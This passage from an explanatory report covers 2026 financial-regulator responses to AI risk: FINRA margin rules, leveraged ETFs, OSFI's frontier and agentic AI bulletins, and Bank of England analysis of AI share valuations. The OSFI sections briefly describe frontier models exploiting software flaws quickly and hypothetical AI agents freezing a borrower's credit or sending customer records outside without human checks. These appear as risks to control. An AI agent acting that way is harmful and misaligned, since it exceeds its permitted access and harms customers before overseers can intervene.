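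*Wall Street is loaded up on margin debt* (Mark, 2026) gives a total of $1,448 billion for October. The blog is a weaker source than FINRA's own table, but the number is close to September's and fits the slower growth since the spring.

| End of month | Margin debt | A year earlier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | $1,417 billion | $1,023 billion | 38.6% |
| September 2026 | $1,480 billion | $1,126 billion | 31.4% |
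| October 2026 | $1,448 billion | $1,184 billion | 22.3% |

Investors were therefore still borrowing far more than a year earlier, but the annual growth rate had fallen by more than half since May, when EconoTimes put it at 53.7%. Paul Ciana, a strategist at Bank of America, told the outlet that earlier market peaks had coincided with borrowing that cooled after extreme growth, so the slowdown is not necessarily reassuring. But there have been few such peaks, so this pattern is a poor basis for predicting the next one.

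Part of the increase probably reflects higher share prices. When the shares in an account rise from $100,000 to $150,000, the owner can borrow more against them without the debt becoming a larger share of their value. A better test compares the debt with the idle cash in customers' brokerage accounts, which FINRA also publishes. Between July 2025 and July 2026, that cash grew by about 11%, from $381 billion to $422 billion. Investors owed $2.68 for every dollar of idle cash at the start and $3.35 at the end, so they had less cash, relative to their debts, to meet a demand from their brokers.

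These numbers support Bailey's view that leverage was rising, but they measure only part of what worried him. FINRA publishes one total for all customers, which doesn't show how much individuals borrowed or how much of the money went into AI shares. The total also leaves out leverage inside funds and in derivatives. An investor who buys a leveraged ETF with savings adds nothing to margin debt, even though the fund uses derivatives or borrowing to increase its exposure.

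FINRA publishes the table without saying whether the totals are too high. It cautions only that some monthly changes may be due to firms revising how they calculate their balances.

### Margin requirements and the end of the day-trading rule

FINRA limits this borrowing through Rule 4210, which includes a maintenance requirement, the minimum share of a position that must remain the investor's own money after the purchase. According to a 2009 PLANADVISER article on exchange-traded funds, the minimum is 25% for ordinary holdings and 30% for short positions, in which an investor sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. An investor with $10,000 of shares must therefore have at least $2,500 of equity in them. If the equity falls below that, the broker can demand more money or sell shares. Brokers may also set stricter limits.

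In 2026 FINRA changed a different part of the rule, which covered day trading, or buying and selling the same security on the same day. The old rule applied special conditions to a "pattern day trader". FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves FINRA "Intraday Margin Standards"*, quoting the SEC, defines this as a customer who makes "four or more day trades within five business days". Such a customer had to keep at least $25,000 in the account. The rule also separately limited how much the customer could buy during the day, an amount called day-trading buying power.

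On 29 December 2025, FINRA proposed to scrap this system, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2026). The SEC approved the change on 14 April 2026. WilmerHale's *SEC Approves Amendments to FINRA Rule 4210 Replacing Day Trading Margin Requirements* (2026) confirms that the change removed every day-trading concept from the rule, including the $25,000 minimum. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-10* (2026) set 4 June as the effective date, with a phase-in period ending on 20 October 2027.

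Under the new test, brokers must calculate an "intraday margin deficit" for most customers' margin accounts, according to Orrick's *FINRA replaces day trading margin requirements with new intraday margin standards* (2026). The test is meant to ensure that an account has enough equity for the positions its owner holds at any point in the trading day.

Under the old rule, an investor with $6,000 who made four day trades in a week became a pattern day trader on the fourth trade and needed another $19,000 to meet the $25,000 minimum. The new rule removes both the trade count and the minimum. But if the investor takes on a position during the day that is too large for a $6,000 account, the broker has to count the shortfall, even if the investor sells before the market closes.

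FINRA said it changed the rule to give customers "more freedom to participate in the markets" and to make their equity match their exposure throughout the day. The new rule is looser for people with small accounts but in one way more exact about risk, since under the old rule a trader with $30,000 could meet the minimum and still take a position too large for the account. The overall effect on leverage is hard to predict, especially while firms are still phasing in the new calculations.

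The rule probably explains little of the record in margin debt, although it took effect in the same month. Borrowing had been growing quickly for months before then, and it fell by $85 billion in July, when the rule was already in force. FINRA also counts debts on the last business day of each month. Loans taken out in the morning and repaid by the afternoon are not included, so even a large rise in day trading with borrowed money could leave the published total unchanged.

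Less than three months before Bailey warned the G20 about leverage in equity markets, FINRA removed a barrier that had kept many small investors from trading frequently on margin. Its stated reasons concerned customers' freedom and the safety of each account, not the effect on the market if many customers had to sell at once.

### Leveraged ETFs and structured notes

FINRA has warned about leveraged ETFs since at least 2009. PLANADVISER reported that year that FINRA had told firms these funds were dangerous, particularly for investors who saw them as a long-term strategy. Some brokers restricted the funds or stopped selling them.

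The danger comes from the daily reset. A fund that aims for twice an index's return does so one day at a time, so over longer periods its return can be quite different from twice the index's. Suppose the index falls from 100 to 90 on Monday, a loss of 10%, and climbs back to 100 on Tuesday, a gain of 11.1%. An investor in an ordinary index fund has lost nothing. The leveraged fund falls 20% on Monday, from 100 to 80, and then gains 22.2% on Tuesday, to reach only 97.8. If the index keeps swinging like this for months, the leveraged fund can lose a large part of its value even if the index ends where it began.

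Diver, in *Regulatory Compliance in Leveraged ETF Sales Practices*, noted that these funds became more popular after regulators in 2022 approved versions tied to a single company's shares. The reset matters more for the single-company versions because one company's share price usually swings more than an index. A retail investor can now make a leveraged bet on one AI company without opening a margin account.

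FINRA also limits how far investors can add their own borrowing to a fund's leverage. Since December 2009, it has multiplied the maintenance requirement, the share of a position that an investor must hold as equity, by the fund's leverage, up to 100%. The 25% minimum becomes 50% for a fund that aims for twice the daily return and 75% for one that aims for three times. With $1,000 of equity, an investor can maintain a $4,000 position in an ordinary fund or a $2,000 position in a fund with double leverage. Both positions gain or lose about as much in a day as $4,000 of the underlying shares.

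This rule stops investors from using leveraged ETFs to get around the margin limits, which protects against excessive leverage in a single account. It does not limit the total amount invested in the funds. If a million investors buy them with their own savings, each account may comply with the rule while the funds become large enough to affect the market.

In May 2026 FINRA began reviewing how firms supervise customers who have put a lot of their money into another complex product, "worst-of" structured notes. The return on such a note depends on whichever of several shares or indexes does worst, and the investor can lose the original investment. A note tied to the shares of three technology companies could produce a heavy loss even if two of them did well. FINRA is asking whether brokers recommend these notes properly and watch for customers who hold too many. It expected the review to affect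 only some of its members.

### FINRA's statements since April 2026

Frontier AI became a prominent subject for financial regulators in April 2026, when OSFI published its bulletin. FINRA's *Notices* from then until 30 November include no title about frontier AI or the valuation of AI companies. The two notices most relevant to investors' borrowing announce the new intraday margin standards and the related interpretations. FINRA's *Guidance* for April to October describes no item as about frontier models, AI share prices or the danger of rising retail leverage. FINRA may still have addressed these subjects in a speech or a members-only alert.

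Canada has a similar regulator, the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), which oversees investment dealers and is separate from OSFI. CIRO did issue an alert devoted to frontier models. Its *Cybersecurity Alert* discusses Anthropic's Claude Mythos and warns that such systems can find weaknesses in software faster than people can, and could help attackers automate parts of an attack. A regulator of brokers can therefore treat frontier AI as part of its job. FINRA's many alerts about individual software flaws deal with the same kind of danger, but they don't warn firms that the number of such flaws might soon rise sharply.

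### Advice to firms or a warning about the system?

FINRA's texts on AI, including the 2026 report, mainly advise individual firms on how to comply with rules that already apply to them. The margin requirements are binding, but FINRA applies them account by account.

The 2026 report's pages on technology suppliers, which Randall did not use, are the best argument for reading it as a warning about financial stability. FINRA had seen more reports of cyber attacks and outages at these suppliers, and wrote that one such event "could potentially impact a large number of member firms". Bailey raised the same risk, third-party concentration, with the G20.

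FINRA had also begun to collect the information needed to manage it. In January 2025 it asked firms which suppliers they relied on for their most important systems, and it has since used the answers to warn firms quickly when a supplier has a problem. Later that year it launched a programme, Cyber & Operational Resilience (CORE), to look for threats across the industry, including "systemic technology failures". The FSB found in October 2025 that authorities often lacked comparable data of this kind, so FINRA may be ahead of many of them in its own field.

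But FINRA did not describe how a failed supplier could disrupt the financial system beyond brokers, and its recommendations were again for individual firms. It suggested that firms keep a list of the outside services they use, check how suppliers use generative AI, and include suppliers when they rehearse their response to an attack. A broker could do all of this and still rely on the same cloud company as most of its competitors.

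## What has OSFI said about AI?

Like FINRA, OSFI began by looking at how the firms it supervises use AI. In 2026, it issued two bulletins about the risks of newer kinds of AI and began to consider minimum standards for banks. It has written far less about the share prices of AI companies.

### The 2024 report and its figures

The report that OSFI and FCAC published in September 2024 is now mainly useful as history. It found that about 50% of institutions used AI in 2023, up from about 30% in 2019, and projected 70% in 2026. A bank that has given its staff one tool for summarising documents counts the same in these figures as a bank whose models decide on thousands of loans. The figures therefore show that AI was spreading, but not how much of Canadian finance depended on it.

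OSFI and FCAC divided the risks of AI into internal ones, which come from an institution's own use of it, and external ones, such as attacks by criminals. A bank whose model treats loan applicants unfairly may face legal claims and lose its customers' trust. The agencies also saw a risk in competition. A bank whose rivals are adopting AI may feel it has to follow before its staff know how to check the results.

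On external risks, the agencies thought generative AI could change which institutions criminals attack. Attackers have traditionally concentrated on larger institutions. For example, an attack that costs $100,000 to prepare isn't worth aiming at a small trust company that might yield $50,000, but it becomes worthwhile if AI cuts the cost to $10,000. This matters to OSFI because it supervises small lenders as well as the big banks.

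That autumn, OSFI named AI as one of two risks that had intensified since the spring. The other was operational resilience, an institution's ability to keep critical services running, or restore them, during a disruption. OSFI decided to strengthen its existing guidelines, starting with the one on models, according to the autumn update to OSFI's *Annual Risk Outlook*.

### The Canadian workshops

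OSFI also sought outside views through the Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence (FIFAI), which it runs with the Global Risk Institute, a research body in Toronto. According to Mondaq's *OSFI pivots to AGILE framework for effective management of AI risks*, the forum's first report dealt with the internal risks of AI and set out four principles: explainability, data, governance and ethics. Explainability means being able to say why a model produced a result, such as why a particular borrower was turned down.

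The second round, FIFAI II, consisted of four workshops between May and November 2025. More than 170 people from banks, insurers, asset managers, consumer groups, universities and government agencies took part. One workshop covered security and cybersecurity, and OSFI listed the workshop's summary as further reading in both of its 2026 bulletins. The October workshop on AI and financial stability took place ten months before Bailey's August letter.

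The final report came out on 23 March 2026 and proposed a framework called AGILE for managing AI's risks and opportunities. Wealth Professional's *OSFI and Global Risk Institute release AGILE framework flagging AI risks* contrasted a possible $298 billion gain in Canada's GDP with the threats to wealth managers. The final report combines the views of many organisations with different interests, so it is better evidence of what worried the Canadian industry than of what OSFI would require. It may still shape later rules. Peter Routledge, the Superintendent of Financial Institutions and head of OSFI, said in October that new standards on AI would probably build on the forum's work.

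### Where the 2026 risk outlook placed AI

OSFI publishes a risk outlook each spring and updates it in the autumn. AI was prominent in the autumn 2024 update, but a year later OSFI emphasized tariffs and the housing market.

| Outlook or update | Main risks | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Mortgages, business lending, funding, integrity and security | Not among the four |
| Autumn 2024 | The same four | One of two risks that had intensified |
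| March 2025 | Integrity and security, business lending, funding, mortgages | Not among the four |
| Autumn 2025 | The same four, plus tariffs and housing strains | Not one of the two additions |
| April 2026 | Mortgages, non-bank financial institutions, funding | Under "Other risks" |
| October 2026 | Geopolitics, economic change, advances in technology | Frontier AI is the main subject |

"Integrity and security" covers threats such as money laundering and foreign interference.

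OSFI's (2026) outlook for 2026–27, dated 14 April, lists risks in order of importance. Mortgages come first, for reasons unrelated to AI. About 3.1 million Canadian mortgages, 52% of the total, were due for renewal by the end of 2027. Of these, 1.3 million were renewing for the first time after starting at the low rates of 2021 and 2022. Many of those households will pay considerably more each month, but OSFI did not expect mortgage losses to seriously damage capital at the vast majority of lenders.

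OSFI next discussed non-bank financial institutions, including leverage in financial markets. It was concerned about hedge funds, which borrow heavily to trade government bonds. They often borrow through repo, in which a fund sells a bond for cash and agrees to buy it back later at a slightly higher price. Canadian banks supply some of the borrowed money.

If borrowing costs jump, or lenders suddenly demand more collateral, the funds may have to sell their bonds quickly. That pushes bond prices down, and the bonds a bank holds as security may then be worth less than the loan. OSFI warned that in an extreme case, banks could take losses and tighten credit for others, which would spread the strain.

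OSFI was also worried about private capital firms, which lend to businesses and buy stakes in them. These firms carry a lot of debt and disclose little, and Canadian institutions' exposure to them has grown considerably. Bailey raised similar concerns about private credit. But OSFI's outlook does not warn about the "rising retail leverage" mentioned in the InvestmentNews summary line.

The outlook links AI to market turbulence only once, under its third risk, funding and liquidity. OSFI wrote that investors' doubts about "debt-funded AI investments by large tech firms" had contributed to episodes of volatility over the past year, along with trade tensions and pressure on government finances. Canadian institutions had nevertheless continued to raise money without much difficulty.

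Future episodes could be harder on Canadian institutions. OSFI noted that they depend on funding in foreign currencies, which makes them vulnerable to shocks in global markets. For example, a bank that borrows US dollars for three months at a time may have to renew the loan while technology shares are collapsing and lenders are holding on to their cash.

OSFI listed AI under "Other risks", with cyber attacks, technology suppliers and several more. It said that adopting AI "creates more points of vulnerability and amplifies existing risks". It also reported that attackers were using AI-enabled tools, and expected flaws in widely used software to remain the most persistent and damaging technology risk. Its plans for the year included cyber exercises based on intelligence about real threats, another collection of data on institutions' outside suppliers, and a look at how some insurers price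 cyber insurance. A wave of AI-enabled attacks could force an insurer to repair its own systems while paying claims to hundreds of businesses affected in the same month.

OSFI placed AI low but described "significant work" on all the risks in that group, so the placing does not mean it thought AI harmless. The outlook does not mention frontier AI, although Canadian bank executives had met regulators about Claude Mythos early that month. OSFI had probably settled most of the text before then. Two weeks after the outlook's date, it wrote to the industry about Mythos by name.

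### The frontier AI bulletin

OSFI's April 2026 bulletin, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, is mainly about how quickly AI models can find and exploit software flaws, with Claude Mythos Preview as its example. Many institutions look for flaws and install patches on fixed schedules. A bank that scans its systems on the first of the month and installs patches on the fifteenth assumes that attackers will need weeks to exploit a new flaw. If a model needs only hours, this schedule leaves the bank open to attack for most of the month.

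The wider system is at risk because many institutions manage software flaws in the same way. OSFI warned of "near-simultaneous exploitation" of those that rely on periodic scans and fixed patch cycles. It also noted that institutions share technology suppliers, which may struggle to keep their services running while they repair one flaw after another. OSFI described frontier AI as a lasting change in the threats institutions face.

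OSFI suggested measures for each stage of an attack:

- **Before an attack:** keep an up-to-date list of the technology behind critical services, test and install patches faster, and use login methods that a fake website cannot defeat.
- **When a patch is not ready:** divide the network into sections and restrict access, so that an intruder who gets into one system cannot reach the rest.
- **During an attack:** use AI to spot unusual behaviour, sort alerts and automate parts of the response.
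- **Afterwards:** restore services from backups, using plans that the institution has already tested in realistic scenarios.

It also recommended cryptographic checks on internal messages. A finance clerk who gets a call asking for an urgent payment can no longer trust that the caller is the chief executive because the voice sounds right. A digital signature that only the chief executive's device can produce is much harder to fake than a voice.

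OSFI acknowledged that frequent updates can cause outages. It advised institutions to simplify how they test and approve changes, and to contain any failure within one part of the network. Bailey gave the G20 a similar warning about hasty patching four months later.

The advice on defensive AI may be harder to follow. OSFI thought institutions without it could face "a widening capability gap", but Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos. According to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online in July, the Canadian government had access to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing the model, but it was unclear which Canadian banks, if any, were using it. Bruce Ross, who heads the AI group at Royal Bank of Canada, told Reuters the industry was building its own AI defences. OSFI did not tell institutions to use any particular model, and many of its suggestions, such as better backups,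 do not require AI.

This bulletin supports the InvestmentNews headline better than OSFI's other statements before August. OSFI wrote in it that the risks from frontier AI extend beyond single institutions to "the broader financial ecosystem". But the bulletin covers only cyber attacks and disruption, not share prices or borrowing.

### The bulletin on generative and agentic AI

OSFI's next bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), is mostly about the AI that institutions use themselves. OSFI was particularly concerned that an AI agent could act on another model's mistake. For example, a generative model might misread a loan contract and report that a borrower has missed a payment. An employee who reads the report may notice the error, but an agent with access to the bank's systems could freeze the borrower's credit line before anyone checks.

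OSFI advised institutions to treat AI output as one input to a decision and to keep a person accountable for decisions with serious consequences. It also suggested restricting models to approved data sources and keeping sensitive information out of public AI tools.

Much of the bulletin is about limiting what agents can do. OSFI suggested giving each agent its own identity, access only to the systems it needs, and passwords or keys that expire quickly. If five agents share one employee's login and one of them sends customer records to an outside address, the bank may be unable to tell which agent did it. Separate identities and logs would help the bank trace the leak. If a key were stolen, a quick expiry would give the thief less time to use it. OSFI also suggested an approval step for high-impact actions.

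Generative AI can write insecure code because it has learned from insecure examples, and an agent may put that code into use without a human check. OSFI recommended testing AI-written code for weaknesses before it is used. It also wanted institutions to control changes to the AI itself, since a new version of a supplier's model can alter how a bank's system behaves even if the bank has changed nothing.

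OSFI came closest to raising a financial stability concern when it discussed outside suppliers. It warned that failures in AI systems could have "correlated impacts across institutions". For example, if ten insurers use the same model to assess claims and an update makes it reject valid ones, all ten may have to stop using it on the same day. OSFI suggested that institutions rehearse such failures, keep manual procedures ready and find out how easily they could switch suppliers. It also wanted institutions to make suppliers disclose their use of AI, because a bank may depend on an AI model that it never chose.

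The bulletin also covers attackers, and recommends that institutions use frontier models to decide which flaws to fix first and to speed up patching. Only institutions with access to a suitable model could follow this advice.

The bulletin does not rank its many suggestions, which is a weakness. A large bank may have the staff to work through them all, but a small trust company would have to decide whether to start with its agents' access rights, its suppliers or its managers' understanding of AI. OSFI advised institutions to match their controls on software changes to the risks of the AI they adopt, which gives smaller firms some room to do less.

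### The guidelines behind the bulletins

Both bulletins are based on three existing OSFI guidelines. The July bulletin also refers institutions to a fourth, E-23, which covers model risk.

| Guideline | Subject | Use in the April bulletin | Use in the July bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-13 | Technology and cyber risk | Governance, patching, detecting and responding to attacks | Governance, data, software changes, agents' access, cyber defence |
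| E-21 | Operational risk and resilience | Governance, keeping critical services running | Preparing for failures of AI systems |
| B-10 | Third-party risk | Suppliers' ability to operate during disruptions | Dependence on AI suppliers |
| E-23 | Model risk | Not cited | Managing model risk across the institution |

The bulletins add no binding rules. OSFI listed measures that "institutions can consider" and described them as sound practices that complement its existing expectations. The April bulletin is firmer on one point. In it, OSFI wrote that it expects institutions' governance to deal adequately with risks from emerging technologies, but it based that expectation on its existing guidelines B-13 and E-21.

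The guidelines carry more weight because, although they are not statutes, OSFI's supervisors use them to judge how well an institution manages its risks. In the April risk outlook, for example, OSFI wrote that it imposes "supervisory consequences" on lenders that do not meet the expectations in its mortgage guideline. A bank that declines to use AI to sort security alerts has broken no rule, but if it patches too slowly to meet B-13, OSFI can press it to improve, whether or not the attackers used AI.

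This arrangement let OSFI respond to Mythos within weeks because it did not have to consult on a new guideline. But the bulletins leave a lot to each institution's judgement. OSFI advised banks to install patches faster without saying how fast, so a bank that takes two days and one that takes two weeks could both claim to have followed the advice. Some of the underlying expectations were also still being phased in. According to the April outlook, those on operational resilience took effect on 1 September 2026, four months after the frontier AI bulletin went out.

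### When the bulletins became public

The 13 July date that Wealth Professional gave for an update to the frontier AI bulletin is almost certainly the date of OSFI's separate bulletin on generative and agentic AI. Reuters reported that OSFI posted that bulletin on a Monday in July, after Reuters had sent the regulator questions the week before. That Monday was 13 July. OSFI presented the bulletin as building on its earlier work on frontier AI, not as a new version of it.

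On 29 April, OSFI emailed the technology, security and risk chiefs of Canada's banks and insurers to introduce a bulletin of "sound practices". Reuters obtained the email through an access-to-information request. In it, OSFI wrote that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation". The frontier AI bulletin opens with nearly the same words, so it is very probably the one OSFI was introducing.

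It is less clear when the public could first read the bulletin, which gives only the month. OSFI had blacked out parts of the email before releasing it, and on 14 July *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OSFI's recommendations were still partly hidden. This suggests that the bulletin was not yet public or that few people had noticed it. McCarthy Tétrault's *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector* gives a publication date of May 2026. But the law firm may have confused the bulletin with a Canadian Centre for Cyber Security document, because it uses the reference number ITSAP.10.050, which OSFI's list of links gives for that document.

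It appears that institutions received OSFI's frontier AI bulletin on 29 April and that it was public by the time Wealth Professional quoted it alongside Bailey's August letter. OSFI therefore warned banks about frontier AI, at first privately, four months before Bailey warned the G20.

Stanciuc found it notable that OSFI had named a product, because regulators usually write about "emerging technologies" in general. OSFI told Reuters that its approach was "technology-neutral" and that it was concerned with how institutions manage risk, not with the technology itself. Naming Mythos is compatible with that approach, because the suggested controls would be just as useful against a similar model from another company.

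### The October update and a possible safety code

On 7 October, at a Global Risk Institute event in Toronto, Routledge said that OSFI was considering an AI "safety code" for financial institutions. Chouiekh (2026) reports in *Canada’s banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks* that he described a move from a largely hands-off approach towards minimum standards for how banks use AI. His reasons included Mythos and other frontier models that criminals could use, as well as agents that operate with very little human oversight, which he called "frightening" when speaking to reporters.

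Routledge thought that Canadian banks were generally prepared for the risks of AI but that some were ahead of others. He wanted a "minimum level of safety or resilience" so that weaknesses at one institution would be less likely to spread. If one bank patches its systems within a day and another takes a month, an attacker can enter through the slower bank and use its connections to reach others. The bulletins cannot guarantee such a minimum, because institutions may choose not to adopt OSFI's suggestions.

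Routledge said OSFI still had no draft of the code and no approved timetable, although a consultation could begin as early as spring 2027. He expected the code to go beyond OSFI's earlier advice on AI and to draw on its work with the FSB and the industry forum. He did not say whether it would be a guideline or something stronger. That choice will affect how much the code adds, since OSFI already has guidelines on technology, suppliers, resilience and models.

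Routledge said OSFI had enough staff overall but needed more AI specialists, at a time when federal agencies were under pressure to limit staff numbers. Without these specialists, a supervisor might confirm that a bank has a policy on AI agents but be unable to tell whether the bank's controls would stop an agent.

On 8 October, the day after Routledge's remarks, OSFI released an autumn risk update focused on frontier AI (OSFI, 2026). According to BNN Bloomberg's *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (2026), the agency said frontier AI can amplify cyber, technology, third-party and reputational risks, and called on institutions to strengthen their governance, controls and testing. Routledge added that resilience gives institutions a competitive advantage as AI advances.

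In less than six months, AI moved from "Other risks" in the spring outlook to the main subject of the autumn update. OSFI's stated reason for concern also changed. In April it mainly described institutions adopting complex AI systems and attackers using better tools, while in October it concentrated on the most capable models. The update does not show that AI had overtaken mortgages as a source of likely losses, because an update is meant to report changes since the spring.

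### Guideline E-23

OSFI updated Guideline E-23, on model risk management, in September 2025 to cover AI and machine learning, according to BLG's *OSFI’s Q3 quarterly release* (2025). The new version takes effect in May 2027. Model risk is the chance that an institution will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or people misuse it. For instance, a bank might set aside too little money for loan losses because its model underestimates how many borrowers will default.

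Older models also make such mistakes, but the cause is often easier to find. If a simple formula turns down a loan because the applicant's debts exceed 40% of income, an employee can see the reason at once. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of details about the applicant in ways that even its developers find hard to explain. Friesen (2026) wrote in July, in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, that banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions.

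E-23 should help with the internal risks that OSFI and FCAC described in 2024. It offers little protection against criminals who use their own frontier model, because the bank cannot control or test that model. For those attacks, OSFI still relies on B-13, E-21 and B-10, and any minimum standards it may introduce.

### A smaller buffer and more tolerance for failure

While OSFI was considering stricter expectations on AI, it was relaxing some financial requirements. In June 2026 it lowered the domestic stability buffer, an extra layer of capital that Canada's largest banks must hold, from 3.5% to 3% of risk-weighted assets. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments counted according to their risk, so a safe government bond adds less to the total than a loan to a struggling company. A bank with $400 billion of risk-weighted assets would need a buffer of $12 billion, down from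 $14 billion. OSFI said the change would give banks more room to support lending and investment.

Routledge explained the thinking behind this on 2 November, as McIntyre (2026) reported in *Peter Routledge thinks Canada’s financial system can handle more failure*. He said the system is "tough enough to take a punch" and that OSFI might have gone too far in protecting the financial sector from shocks, at the expense of innovation and competition. His view began to change after Canada escaped the bank failures that hit the United States in 2023, which made OSFI wonder whether its safeguards were higher than necessary.

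In a September speech, Routledge had said stability would remain OSFI's priority while the agency looked at easing capital requirements for smaller lenders and making it simpler for new firms to enter the market. He still wanted to avoid bank failures, and thought the system could handle them only if they were rare.

Lower capital requirements and stricter standards on AI can be consistent, because they address different dangers. Capital absorbs losses, so it would help a bank survive a wave of defaults or a fall in the value of its investments, but it cannot restore a payment system that attackers have shut down. The cut in the buffer is therefore more relevant to Bailey's warning about markets than to his warning about cyber attacks. If AI shares fell sharply and businesses began to default, Canada's largest banks would enter the downturn with a somewhat smaller required buffer. But a bank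 that must hold less capital can keep lending more easily, which may help the economy through a mild shock.

Routledge's tolerance for occasional failures is harder to reconcile with OSFI's warnings about frontier AI. Competition usually brings down the weakest firms one at a time, and healthier banks can take over their customers. An attack on a shared supplier could disable many lenders at once, including well-run ones. Small and new lenders may also have fewer security staff, and the 2024 report warned that cheaper attacks could make small institutions more attractive targets. If OSFI makes it easier for such firms to enter the market, the safety code will have to be affordable for them.

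## How could AI share prices and borrowed money destabilise markets?

In his August letter, Bailey explained only briefly how expensive AI shares and growing leverage could combine to cause damage. The Bank of England, which he also heads, went into much more detail in its July and November 2026 reports on financial stability. Bailey sits on the committee responsible for these reports, so they are a good guide to his reasoning but not independent confirmation of it.

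A fall in AI shares could grow into a wider problem like this:

1. A few AI companies make up a large part of the stock market, at prices that assume big future profits.
2. Investors get bad news, such as delays in building data centres, and the shares fall.
3. Investors who bought with borrowed money have to sell, even if they think the shares are now cheap.
4. Their sales push prices down further, so more investors have to sell.
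5. Lenders and funds lose money. They may then lend less or sell other assets, such as government bonds, which hurts people who never owned an AI share.

The process can stop early. If a pension fund with spare cash buys the shares that borrowers are selling, prices may settle before any lender takes a loss.

### High prices in a few companies

According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, up from about a quarter in 2022. The S&P 500 accounts for around half the value of the world's listed shares, so these AI companies were worth roughly a quarter of the global total.

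Sky News' *Artificial intelligence could cause global economic downturn* (2026) reported that a single chipmaker, evidently Nvidia, made up more than 7% of the S&P 500. Someone with $10,000 in an ordinary S&P 500 fund therefore had about $5,000 in AI companies, including at least $700 in Nvidia.

The Bank used the excess CAPE yield to judge whether shares are expensive. This is companies' average inflation-adjusted earnings over ten years, as a percentage of their share price, minus the inflation-adjusted yield on government bonds. If shares earn 2.5% of their price and government bonds yield 2% after inflation, investors get only half a percentage point extra for taking the risk of owning shares. In July the measure for the S&P 500 was close to levels last seen in the dot-com bubble around 2000.

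AI was only part of the reason. When the Bank left out the 30 shares most affected by AI, the measure was still around its lowest since 2007. Disappointment about AI could therefore hit a market in which other shares are expensive too. However, the measure can overstate how expensive shares are, because it uses average profits over the past ten years. A company whose profits have tripled in three years will look expensive even if the new profits last.

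Bailey is optimistic about AI. He called it most likely the next general-purpose technology, one that changes work across the whole economy, according to the Bank of England's transcript of the press conference for the July report. But he gave three reasons why share prices could be wrong. Investors may overestimate future profits from AI. The gains may take longer than expected, as they did with earlier technologies that needed further inventions to become useful. And investors have priced every AI company as a winner, although most people can no longer name the early leaders of the internet.

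The European Central Bank similarly wrote in the foreword to its November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that valuations depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI-related companies.

### A margin call

Suppose an investor owns $20,000 of shares and bought half of them with a $10,000 loan from a broker. The investor's equity is the value of the shares minus the loan, so it starts at $10,000. Under the 25% maintenance requirement in FINRA's margin rule, equity must be at least a quarter of the shares' value. If the shares are worth V dollars, the broker demands more money when:

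V − 10,000 < 0.25 × V

This is true when V is below $13,333, so the margin call comes after V has fallen by one third. By then the investor has lost $6,667, two thirds of the original $10,000.

If the shares fall to $12,000, the investor has $2,000 of equity but needs $3,000. Paying the broker $1,000 would cover the shortfall. An investor without the cash has to sell $4,000 of shares, because $2,000 of equity can support a position of only $8,000. Each dollar of shortfall therefore leads to four dollars of sales in a market that is already falling.

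With a stricter requirement of 40%, the margin call would come at $16,667, after a drop of only one sixth. If a broker raises its requirement from 25% to 40% after shares have fallen by a fifth, its customers may have to sell even if prices fall no further.

The broker in this example loses money only if the shares fall below $10,000, half their original value, before it can sell them. Ordinary margin loans therefore protect the lender fairly well, but they do so by making the borrower sell, which can worsen the fall for everyone else.

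### Leveraged funds must sell after a fall

A leveraged ETF also has to sell after a fall, as part of its daily reset.

A fund with $10 billion of assets that aims for twice the daily return of an index needs $20 billion of exposure to that index. If the index falls by 5%, the exposure shrinks to $19 billion and the fund loses $1 billion, which leaves it with $9 billion of assets. It then needs only $18 billion of exposure for the next day, so it has to sell $1 billion.

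For a fund with assets A and multiple L, the required trade after a daily return r is:

A × L × (L − 1) × r

A negative answer means that the fund sells, and a positive one means that it buys. The sales grow quickly with the multiple:

| Daily multiple of a $10 billion fund | Assets after a 5% fall | Exposure after the fall | Exposure needed | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary fund) | $9.5 billion | $9.5 billion | $9.5 billion | None |
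| 2 | $9 billion | $19 billion | $18 billion | $1 billion |
| 3 | $8.5 billion | $28.5 billion | $25.5 billion | $3 billion |

Inverse funds, which gain when an index falls, add to these sales. A $10 billion fund that aims for the exact opposite of the index's return has $10.5 billion of assets after a 5% fall, but its bet against the index has shrunk to $9.5 billion. It must sell another $1 billion to make the two match.

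The formula assumes that investors do not add or withdraw money that day. If investors put $500 million into the fund with double leverage, it needs another $1 billion of exposure and no longer has to sell. Withdrawals would make it sell more.

In July the Bank of England estimated that leveraged share ETFs in the US held around $200 billion. The funds had grown considerably in recent months, especially those holding AI-related shares, and their main holders were retail investors, according to the Bank's market contacts. If all of these funds aimed for double the daily return, a 5% fall in everything they track would require about $20 billion of sales. If they all aimed for triple, the figure would be $60 billion.

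Leveraged funds also buy when prices rise, so they may have helped push AI shares up. In *Financial Stability Report Press Conference*, Bailey (2026) compared the situation with the months before the sell-off of summer 2024, when volatility was "substantially amplified".

### Hedge funds and the banks that lend to them

Hedge funds borrow from prime brokers, which are usually divisions of large banks. The Bank of England reported that hedge funds' balances with prime brokers for trading shares had risen by around 40% in a year, to a record. Many of the funds had also crowded into the same sectors, such as semiconductors.

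Suppose a hedge fund has $1 billion of its own money and borrows $3 billion to buy $4 billion of chip shares. A 15% fall costs it $600 million, leaving $400 million of equity in a position worth $3.4 billion. If its lender requires 25% equity, the fund can keep only $1.6 billion of shares and has to sell the other $1.8 billion.

When AI shares fall, a fund that owns both chip shares and government bonds may sell the bonds to raise cash, because they are usually easier to sell quickly than a large block of chip shares. Those sales could raise the government's borrowing costs. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said at the July press conference that the hedge funds active in UK government bonds also trade across many other markets.

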